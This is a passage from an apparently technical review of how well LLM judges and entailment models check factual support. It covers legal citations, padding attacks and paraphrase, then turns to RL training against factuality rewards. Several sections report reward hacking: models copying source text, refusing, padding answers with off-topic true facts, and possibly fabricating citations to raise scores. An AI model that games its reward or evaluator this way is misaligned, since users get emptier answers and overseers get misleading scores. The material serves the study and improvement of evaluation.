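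The Pearson figures may understate the judges' accuracy. A judge that applied Rashkin's rule perfectly, failing the whole answer for a single wrong detail, would give A0 a score of 1 and every other version 0. Its Pearson correlation with the error level would be −0.71, which is about what the six judges achieved. A method that counts claims has an advantage here because the levels were built by changing more and more details. Counting errors matters for ranking systems by how many they make, but it isn't necessary for a yes-or-no verdict on support.

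The order of the scores is more informative. The strict judge would have a tie-adjusted Kendall's tau of −0.63, and all six judges did better. Their scores therefore reflected some differences between bad answers and worse ones, though less reliably than the claim-based methods. Prometheus 2 had a more basic problem in that its scores stayed fairly flat, often too low for correct answers or too high for wrong ones, even though its developers had trained it specifically for judging.

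Gharsallah and colleagues did not test edits that preserve the facts, and they acknowledge that an evaluator can track real errors well even when padding easily inflates its scores.

### The right case but the wrong page

Legal citations provide a harder test, because a page can discuss the right subject without supporting the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and altered some of them in three ways:

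- **Easy:** a citation from an unrelated document replaces the original.
- **Medium:** another case cited in the same document replaces the original (court opinions only).
- **Hard:** the case stays the same, but the page number changes.

The judge received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to determine whether the cited text supported the claim.

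Verma tested 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On court opinions, they caught 94.8 to 99.8 per cent of the easy errors and 73.6 to 93.0 per cent of the medium ones, but only 36.5 to 60.6 per cent of the hard ones. They did better on briefs, catching 51.5 to 82.7 per cent of the hard errors.

These percentages are true negative rates, because catching a wrong citation means rejecting an unsupported claim. The table shows results for five of the models on court opinions. The stricter prompt told the models to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on topic.

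| Model | TNR on wrong pages | TPR on valid citations | TNR, stricter prompt | TPR, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 95.9 | 51.5 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 88.8 | 66.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 86.9 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 89.0 | 67.7 | 86.3 |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages with the ordinary prompt, but only because it rejected so many citations, including a third of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 96 per cent of the valid citations, but also about 64 per cent of the wrong pages. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's rejection of wrong pages from 48.5 to 59.8 per cent and its acceptance of valid citations from 84.4 to 86.9 per cent.

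On court opinions, the stricter prompt raised the true negative rate by more than it lowered the true positive rate for 13 of the 14 configurations, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the average of the two rates rose. Verma's conclusion that the prompt made the models more sceptical in general, without making them more selective, therefore seems too pessimistic.

To find out why the models missed wrong pages, Verma read GPT-5's explanations. In one example, a court opinion quotes an earlier case as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". The altered citation points to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it, citing a sentence about context that isn't on the page. Similarly, about two-thirds of the explanations for missed errors cited express statements that weren't on the page. When a missed error involved a direct quotation, the quoted words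 were absent from the page 92 per cent of the time.

Verma attributes these mistakes to topical overlap, where the models treat a page on the right subject as support. Memory could also cause them, because the claim is usually true of the case as a whole, and a model that saw the opinion in training may recall what another page says. GPT-5 would then be making the error in condition d of the counterfactual test, where a claim is true but the source doesn't support it. Running the test on unpublished opinions would help separate the two explanations.

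A few of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, because courts often repeat a point. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of valid and altered citations, and agreed with Verma's labels 88 per cent of the time for court opinions and 84 per cent for briefs. Labelling errors at that rate would lower the measured TNR, but they are too few to explain why the models missed 40 per cent or more of the wrong pages.

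### Contradictions and false alarms

Judges do much better when the source directly contradicts a claim. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in each of a set of source passages, for example turning a 48 per cent rise in basketball attendance into a 35 per cent rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed. When an answer repeated the planted error, the judges caught it 84.6 per cent of the time.

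Comparing this directly with Verma's results is risky because the tasks and models differ, but a difference in that direction makes sense. The original passage gives the correct figure, so the judge can find the conflict. A wrong page often contains nothing that conflicts with the claim, so the judge has to detect that support is missing. Missing support may also be the more common problem in practice, as it was in Song and colleagues' sample of model responses.

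Selvam and Ghosh also examined apparent false alarms, where a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the planted error. A reviewer checked 25 of the 209 and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error. Two answers had the wrong label, and one case was unclear. In one of the valid detections, an answer credited changes in lease accounting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while the source credited the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

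This is good evidence that automatic labels can make judges look worse than they are. It doesn't show that false alarms are very rare, because with none in 25 cases the true share could be as high as about 12 per cent. The sample was also targeted, and only one person reviewed it. Most of the 209 flags were on answers that refused the question or reported conflicting evidence, so we can learn little from the review about whether judges reject accurate paraphrases. The closest evidence comes from 14 answers that gave the original fact despite the altered passages, and none of the 42 verdicts on them was a false alarm.

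The design also tested whether judges are lenient towards their own answers. The model that wrote an answer was only 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch the planted error in it than the other two judges were (95 per cent interval −2.7 to +1.7). This makes it less likely that GPT-4o-mini did well in Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment simply because it was scoring its own rewrites, though the models and the task are different.

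### Padding and paraphrase with newer judges

Zhang tried padding on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, using 40 answers to TruthfulQA questions and 50 to ASQA questions. The padding was a fixed sentence saying that it was stylistic filler and should not change the factual content. In a separate test, Zhang added a sentence to the reference, warning that it might contain unrelated details.

| Judge and method | Verdicts changed by padding, TruthfulQA (%) | Verdicts changed by padding, ASQA (%) | Verdicts changed by the added warning, ASQA (%) |
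|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, splits the answer | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, splits the answer | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6, overall judgement | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1, overall judgement | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Padding changed at most 5 of 50 verdicts (10 per cent), and some changes may be random variation between runs. Zhang counts changes in either direction, so the figures don't show how often padding helped an answer. The attack was also mild, because the added sentence says it is harmless and the prompts already told the judges to ignore verbosity and style. A sentence claiming that the source supports the answer, like the one Ramprasad and Wallace used, would be a better test.

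Zhang also replaced each reference with one from another example, which changed 34 to 50 per cent of the verdicts on ASQA but no more than 5 per cent on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is surprising because half of the answers were copies of their original reference, so about half of the verdicts should have changed. The judges' memory of the correct answers doesn't seem to explain this, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from at least 95 per cent to between 55 and 75 per cent when Zhang removed the references.

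The way the references were swapped may be a simpler explanation. Each question appears twice in the data, once with a correct or complete answer and once with a wrong or partial one, and both rows have the same reference. If each row took the reference from the next row, every correct answer would have kept its own reference. Almost no TruthfulQA verdicts would then change, and about half of the ASQA verdicts would, which is close to what Zhang found. It is hard to draw any conclusion from this test without knowing how the references were swapped.

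The most relevant recent experiment on paraphrase comes from a different task. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave judges records of AI agents playing a text-based game and asked which step had caused the failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not told that the step was faulty, then reworded the agent's reasoning at that step. Across 285 records, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.2 to +4.9, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 0.4. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. People judged 56 of 60 sampled rewrites equivalent to the original and the other 4 only slightly different.

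A model's accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change, as happened with the entailment models that Verma, Lal and colleagues tested. Finding a faulty step is also different from judging whether a source supports a claim, because a judge doesn't need to compare the wording of a claim and a source to recognise a mistake such as placing a book before finding it.

None of these 2026 studies includes the most direct test, which is to reword supported claims without changing their meaning and count how often a current frontier model changes its verdict. Wu, Ho and colleagues ran a similar experiment with open models, but used claims about tables and figures. The evidence that the newest judges resist paraphrase therefore comes from an older, smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and from related tasks.

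### How training can make a judge easier to fool

Xu and Gao's study also suggests why a prompted model may be more robust than a specialised one. In 310 of the 311 game records, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step, an accidental result of how the benchmark's makers inserted the errors. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, is therefore right 99.7 per cent of the time.

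Xu and Gao trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on the benchmark's labels. Both scored at least 99.7 per cent, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the faulty step, which removed the clue but left the error in place.

| Judge | Change in accuracy after the clue was removed (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | −9.0 |
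| Qwen3-8B, before training | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | −31 to −36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after training | −98 to −99 |

The most useful comparison is between Qwen3-8B before and after training, because both results come from the same model. Training on the labels taught it to depend on the clue. Specialised evaluators could also learn to depend on copied wording if copied claims are usually correct in their training data. A prompted model isn't trained on such labels, though it can still pick up habits from its general training.

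SEVA, the verifier built by Yuan and colleagues, is a trained version of Qwen2.5-3B that writes out its reasoning, as a prompted judge might. It matches parts of the claim to parts of the source, checks them step by step, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. If it rejects a claim, it also names one of six types of error and suggests a correction.

SEVA rejected a plain paraphrase even though it wrote out its reasoning. In the source, a regulation "was enacted with the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output", and the claim was that the policy was implemented to reduce emissions. SEVA rejected the claim because "emissions" is broader than "greenhouse gas output". Yet it treated a 30 per cent fall in deaths and a fall of "approximately one-third" as equivalent, in an example that Yuan and colleagues present as a success.

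The rejected paraphrase is one chosen example, but SEVA rejects too many attributable claims in general. It rejected 35.9 per cent of those in ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 labelled claims.

Yuan and colleagues blame the reward they used in training. A correct verdict earns 0.15, and the diagnosis can earn up to another 0.15. SEVA gets no diagnosis points if it wrongly accepts an unsupported claim, but it gets 30% of them (0.045) if it wrongly rejects a supported claim and names an error. The rest of the reward depends mostly on the format and the written reasoning.

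A short calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is attributable. Ignoring a small term for confidence, accepting the claim earns 0.30*p* on average, and rejecting it with a full diagnosis earns 0.30(1 − *p*) + 0.045*p*. The two are equal when

p = 0.30 / 0.555 ≈ 0.54.

SEVA therefore earns the most reward by rejecting any claim that it rates as less than 54 per cent likely to be attributable, whereas a neutral reward would set the threshold at 50 per cent. This supports Yuan and colleagues' explanation, but the push towards rejection is small. SEVA already rejected 31.8 per cent of attributable claims before this stage of training, so the reward can account for only about 4 points of the 35.9 per cent it rejected afterwards. Most of these wrong rejections must have another cause, such as the base model or the roughly 5,000 examples that GPT-4o-mini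 annotated for SEVA's initial training. Over the same stage, the share of unsupported claims that SEVA accepted fell from 38.5 to 25.4 per cent.

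## What happens when models are trained to raise a factuality score

Anyone can exploit an evaluator with noisy scores by rewording a text several times and keeping the version that scores highest. Training repeats this kind of selection many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. Random errors in the scores mostly cancel out over many prompts, but any feature that consistently raises scores becomes more common. Suppose that all the responses to each prompt are equally accurate, but the half with the most copied wording always scores 0.05 above average and the other half 0.05 below. Training then favours copying on every prompt, and the model learns to copy more.

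Many of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO. It gives each response an advantage,

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε),

where R is the response's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable. Because of the division by σ, small differences in reward can matter as much as large ones. If all the responses to a prompt are equally accurate and their rewards differ by only 0.01 because of wording, GRPO pushes towards the favoured wording about as hard as it pushes towards accuracy on a prompt where accuracy varies widely.

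### Entailment as a reward

An early experiment produced a large improvement that human readers confirmed. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarisers on BBC articles from XSum. The reward was the logarithm of the probability, according to an entailment model, that the article entails the summary. They expected that this reward alone might lead to copying or to summaries with little information, so they added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each token, the reward was

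r = (1 − α) · r_entail + α · log(π_start / π_trained).

π_start and π_trained are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model assign to that token. The entailment reward arrives only at the end of the summary. The second term is negative whenever the trained model assigns a token a higher probability than the starting model did, so the trained model loses reward for writing text the starting model would rarely have written. A larger α keeps the two models closer together.

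The table gives the results for the largest summariser, with 11 billion parameters. Three people rated each of 100 summaries.

| Measure | Before training | Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | Stronger penalty (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward model (%) | 63.9 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| Attributable, according to people (%) | 27.3 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Covers the important information, according to people (%) | 61.6 | 78.0 | 70.6 |
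| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Coverage (%) | 68.9 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

With the weak penalty, the share of attributable summaries doubled, and people also found the summaries more concise and better at covering the important points. This gain was real, but it was probably easier to achieve on XSum than elsewhere, because people considered only 23.6 per cent of the dataset's own reference summaries attributable. The starting model had learned from such examples to invent details, so it could improve a lot by leaving those details out.

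The summaries also became shorter and overlapped more with the articles. Roit and colleagues conclude from the density figures that the model was not copying. A density of 0.98 is low, and coverage would rise even without copying if the model stopped using names that do not occur in the article.

The gap between the first two rows is more worrying. Even if the entailment model accepted every summary that people considered attributable, it must also have accepted about 50 per cent of the unattributable ones before training (36.6 out of 72.7) and 88 per cent after training with the weak penalty (38.1 out of 43.4). The true negative rate therefore fell from at most 50 per cent to at most 12 per cent, though these figures are rough because people rated only a sample. The evaluator had not changed, but training had removed the errors it could detect and left the rest.

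Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 added a small detail that was not in the article, such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article gave no title for him. The entailment model had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts learned in training. More training on the same reward could do little to prevent them.

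Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training with the stronger penalty. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time, and in 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". The vaguer sentence is more likely to be supported by the source, but it gives the reader less information. The smallest model they trained, with 220 million parameters, went much further and cut its summaries to about half the length of the reference summaries.

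### When the reward counts supported sentences

Copying became a much bigger problem when Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to write longer answers. The models received a question and several retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified as supported by the passages.

They measured copying as the share of an answer's words that fall in runs of five or more words appearing verbatim in the passages. They also counted vacuous sentences, which the evaluator accepts even when it is given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA questions, with all figures except length in per cent.

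| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Reward minus a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO raised the reward almost to its maximum by turning the model's responses into short, mostly copied fragments, which contained far fewer of the expected answers.

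A little algebra explains the copying. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that have support, s_a the same share for sentences the model writes itself, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a),

so it rises with ρ whenever copied sentences are the more reliable kind. They are, and people agree. In human-labelled answers from a dataset called RAGTruth, 12.2 per cent of self-written sentences lacked support, compared with 1.9 per cent of copied ones. At those rates, raising the copied share from 30 to 70 per cent raises the reward from 0.91 to 0.95, even if the model's own sentences are no more accurate than before.

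Since the calculation uses human labels, even a perfect evaluator would give the model the same incentive to copy. Many evaluators overrate copied wording, which would strengthen that incentive, but fixing this fault would not remove it. Copying isn't always bad. Pham and colleagues accept that plain factuality rewards may suit applications that call for verbatim quotation. This run looks like reward hacking because of the loss of content.

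### Penalties that move the problem

The drift penalty held copying at its original level in the ASQA run above, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter. On the two Llama models in the study, average copying rose even with the penalty. A drift penalty limits how far the model moves in total, whether towards accuracy or towards copying, and a model that already copies often can copy more without drifting far.

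The copy penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused 64.5 per cent of the questions. Refusals and vacuous sentences rose to almost the same level, so many of the vacuous sentences were probably refusals. Offline training also increased copying, though by less. DPO, which learns from pairs of ready-made answers, raised copying to 53.4 per cent when the better-supported answer in each pair was preferred. Copying still rose to 44.9 per cent when the two answers contained nearly equal amounts of copied text.

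Pham and colleagues attribute part of the problem to GRPO, which gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence is reinforced if the rest of the answer scores well. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it raised the probability of 72.0 per cent of the copied ones, 75.5 per cent of the self-written, informative and supported ones, and 58.8 per cent of the vacuous ones. These rates are too similar for a model to learn which kind of sentence to write.

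Their alternative scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if at least half of its words are copied, if the evaluator accepts it from the question alone, or if the passages do not support it. Any other sentence earns

1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5),

where p is the evaluator's probability of support. A sentence with p = 0.9 earns 0.85, and one with p = 0.6 earns only 0.26. The algorithm then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers to the same question.

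Averaged over five datasets, this training reduced copying by Qwen3.5-9B from 28.1 to 22.2 per cent and raised the number of supported, self-written sentences per answer from 2.2 to 3.0. The share of self-written sentences that lacked support fell from 4.7 to 2.9 per cent, according to a judge from a different model family that was not used in training. The best evidence is from human evaluation, which found 24.8 per cent of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2 per cent before training.

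The method's copy test detects only exact matches, so a model could change every fourth word of a copied sentence and still earn credit. Pham and colleagues checked for near-copies and found fewer than before training in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The trained models also refuse less often when the passages contain no answer, and the study's judge preferred the untrained model's refusals on those questions.

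### True statements about something else

Models that answer without a supplied document can also raise their scores by changing the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The response had high factual precision and plenty of detail, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

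They therefore built a reward with three parts. If S is the number of claims that VeriScore finds supported and T is the total number of claims, then

R = S/(1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J.

J is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term stands for precision, the second for detail and the third for relevance and general quality. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

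Chen and colleagues compared several weightings with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the base model's. All figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
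| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, heavy weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The precision reward raised precision by 24.7 points, but the judge rated the responses as less useful. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. For a response with 20 claims, winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, about as much as turning two unsupported claims into supported ones.

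The second trained model had the best factuality scores and the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues read its responses and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. It is less clear that the detail term caused this, because with λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, far less than the precision term. Each weighting has only one result, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the gap.

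About half of the precision gain came before reinforcement learning began. To prepare training examples, Chen and colleagues had the base model write ten responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest precision, which favoured responses with fewer facts. Training on those examples raised precision from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent and reduced the supported claims per response from 23.5 to 17.5.

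The gains also depend on the metric. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to compute the training reward and to score the final responses, though they ran it with different language models for each, and nobody checked the responses by hand. They acknowledge that their models may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

### Why the precision term favours longer answers

Rewards for factual precision usually shorten responses, since a response with one safe claim has perfect precision. But the responses in the table contained more supported claims even when the reward had no detail term. This is partly because of the 1 in the denominator of S/(1 + T), which Chen and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero.

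| Supported claims | All claims | Precision, S/T | Reward term, S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 21 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 70 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

A response with a single correct claim scores lower than a ten-claim response with three errors. At a precision of 0.70, going from 10 claims to 30 adds 0.04 to the score, and further claims add less. The formula prevents models from retreating into one-line answers by rewarding any supported claim, whatever its topic.

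A reward for recall can be more selective if it specifies which facts count. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found that models trained on FActScore rewards consistently gained precision but lost recall. For each training question, they sampled eight responses from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the important supported ones. Part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new response covers correctly. Irrelevant facts don't raise this part, but true ones can still raise another part, which averages a truthfulness score over all claims in the response.

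### Five methods on a common benchmark

Published gains are hard to compare because each team uses its own models, prompts and metrics. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026) reproduced five training methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the results the same way. The table shows the results on 490 requests for biographies. The last two columns use only claims that a language model classified as relevant to the request.

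| Method | What earns reward | Claims per response | Precision (%) | Filtered precision (%) | Filtered F1@20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | Higher precision than another response | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | Above-average F1, plus supported sentences | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers or refusals, plus supported reasoning | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
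| Chen and colleagues | The three-part reward | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | Short answers that match the model's estimated knowledge | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies were about three words long. It was trained on short answers to quiz-like questions and kept answering that way when asked for a biography. The only other significant improvement was the 1.7-point gain in filtered F1 for Chen and colleagues' method, which was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed K from 20 to 23. No method was significantly better than the untrained model on a second set of long-form prompts or on either of two sets of short questions.

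This is weak evidence against the methods at full strength. Amatya and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' method for 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Biography precision rose from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent, compared with a published rise from 25.9 to 47.1. The average reward hardly rose during training, so the run cannot show what happens once a model has learned to raise it. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance between runs.

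Their tests of the original set-ups are more informative about the individual methods. Over 190 prompts, FactAlign's released model made more supported claims per response than the model it started from (32.4 compared with 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 compared with 14.7). A useful factuality reward should have this effect, though the comparison did not check relevance. FLAME again improved factual precision, but a judge preferred its responses to those from ordinary training only 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent in the original study.

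KnowRL shows how refusals can raise an accuracy score. Its released model's accuracy on 500 short factual questions rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, which matches the published improvement. But this measure counts only the questions the model answered. The refusal rate rose from 10 to 93 per cent, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

The reward encourages refusal. A correct answer scores 2, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 1. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. Several of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the model refusing almost everything. Refusing can be sensible for a model that is usually wrong, but a rise in accuracy from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent does not reveal that the model can now answer fewer questions correctly.

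### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler claims" for claims that are true but do not address the prompt. Their first rerun of Chen and colleagues' method mistakenly left out the relevance term, and the model repeated the Leon Wildes pattern. Asked for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

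Adding the relevance term made little difference in the second rerun. The judge's approval adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so a page of true but off-topic statements still gets a higher reward than a relevant answer with several errors. In both reruns, responses with more filler claims tended to have higher rewards.

The evidence that training caused the filler is weaker. With every method except FAITH, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler. The method by Chen and colleagues was at the bottom of that range, at 36 per cent. Amatya and colleagues thus show that the reward can be hacked with filler, but not that the model learned to add more of it in this short run. The win rates in the full-length experiment are better evidence that training can increase irrelevant material.

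For the methods that wrote full responses, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other long-form prompts. The true drops are probably smaller, because the relevance filter also removed many relevant claims. In a human check, it was correct on 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed.

### How the scoring affects the results

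Changing the evidence affected precision more than any of the training methods did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote full responses. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1 to 14.0 per cent. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Chen and colleagues' method went from scoring slightly below the untrained model to scoring significantly above it, although its responses were the same.

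Scores also depend on other parts of the procedure. When VeriScore was run twice on the same responses, it extracted identical claims from fewer than half of them. F1@K for the untrained model's biographies ranged from 33 to 44 per cent depending on K, which researchers often set to the median number of claims across the models they are comparing. Switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the grades on one set of short questions.

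Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's results. Where the two agreed, 97 per cent of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65 per cent of its rejections were, so its main fault is rejecting supported claims. The untrained model's biographies averaged 12.0 accepted claims and 15.6 rejected ones. If the same error rates applied to all of these claims, the true share supported would be about 62 per cent instead of 43. This estimate is rough, because the sample was not representative and the annotators agreed on whether a claim was supported in only 78 per cent of cases.

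These errors also matter for training. If a model loses reward for true claims with hard-to-find evidence, training encourages it to state well-documented facts instead. That would make its responses easier to verify, but it could also push them towards the general statements that Chen and colleagues observed.

### Fabricated citations

Language models may also fabricate citations because their training rewards how responses look. In a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested three open base models and nine open models with post-training (the instruction and preference training that turns a base model into an assistant). Asking for citations raised the share of responses with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 per cent in the post-trained models but lowered it in the base models.

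Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It preferred post-trained responses to base-model ones 86 per cent of the time, but only 52 per cent of the time when both had the same number of citations, so its preference depended almost entirely on quantity. An evaluator that counts sources without checking that they exist could therefore reward fabrication.

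But Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and calls reward hacking only a possible explanation. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations they cannot supply. The finding also has limited bearing on factuality evaluators, which do use the source.

### Have models learned stock phrases or paraphrases?

The documented shortcuts in these training runs are brevity, refusal, copying and irrelevant facts. None of the runs is known to have taught a model to add a stock phrase such as "The document discusses", or to raise the score by rewording claims without changing their meaning. The vacuous sentences in the copy-penalty run come closest to stock phrases, but many of them were probably refusals. The vaguer wording that Roit and colleagues found removes information, so it does change the meaning.

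One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model happens to write. Qwen3.5-9B copied 39 per cent of its words before training, so GRPO had plenty of copied sentences to reward. A model rarely ends an answer by saying that the answer agrees with its source, so GRPO seldom has such a sentence to reward. A drift penalty further discourages such unusual text.

Longer training may overcome this obstacle. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to reason using rewards from a language-model evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the written reasoning became formulaic and unrelated to the task. Using known correct answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that ended with the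 model giving generic, content-free responses to every kind of question. In both cases the evaluator judged whether answers were correct without a source document, so the results show only that training can lead a model to produce empty text when an evaluator rewards it.

Paraphrases that raise the score would be harder to notice. The studies above measured copying, length and relevance, but they did not match individual claims before and after training, and a copied sentence may state the same fact as the paraphrase it replaced. A direct test would pair claims that state the same fact, one from the starting model and one from the trained model, and score both against the same source. If the evaluator used in training scored the trained model's wording higher, but people and other evaluators rated the two equally, the model would have learned to paraphrase in ways that raise the score.

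## What evaluator errors do to benchmarks and rankings

Leaderboards usually reduce an evaluator's verdicts to one number per system, such as the share of claims the evaluator rejected. In that number, a wrongly accepted claim can offset a wrongly rejected one, but the two kinds of mistake cancel out only by chance. An evaluator that is sensitive to wording makes them in different proportions for different systems.

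### From mistakes on claims to a system's score

Let *e* be the true share of a system's claims that the source does not support. The evaluator correctly rejects a share TNR of these. It also wrongly rejects a share 1 − TPR of the supported claims, which make up 1 − *e* of the total. The measured error rate is therefore

q = e × TNR + (1 − e) × (1 − TPR).

Suppose two systems both have a true error rate of 10 per cent, but one copies from its sources and the other paraphrases. The evaluator is lenient with copied wording and strict with new wording, as Godbole and Jia found in their overlap test.

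| System | TPR | TNR | Real errors rejected (%) | Supported claims rejected (%) | Measured error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.95 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Paraphrases | 0.75 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 31.0 |

The copying system scores more than 20 points higher than the paraphrasing system because of style alone. Its score is close to the true value only because the evaluator misses about as many errors (5 per cent of all claims) as it wrongly flags (4.5 per cent). Balanced accuracy does not reveal this bias, since it is higher for the paraphrasing system (0.80) than for the copying one (0.725).

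Even if the paraphrasing system made no errors, its measured error rate would still be 25 per cent. The copying system would need a true error rate of 44 per cent to score as badly. As a system becomes more accurate, false alarms make up a larger share of its rejected claims. At a true error rate of 2 per cent, they would account for about 94 per cent of the paraphrasing system's rejected claims.

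### Equally accurate evaluators, different error rates

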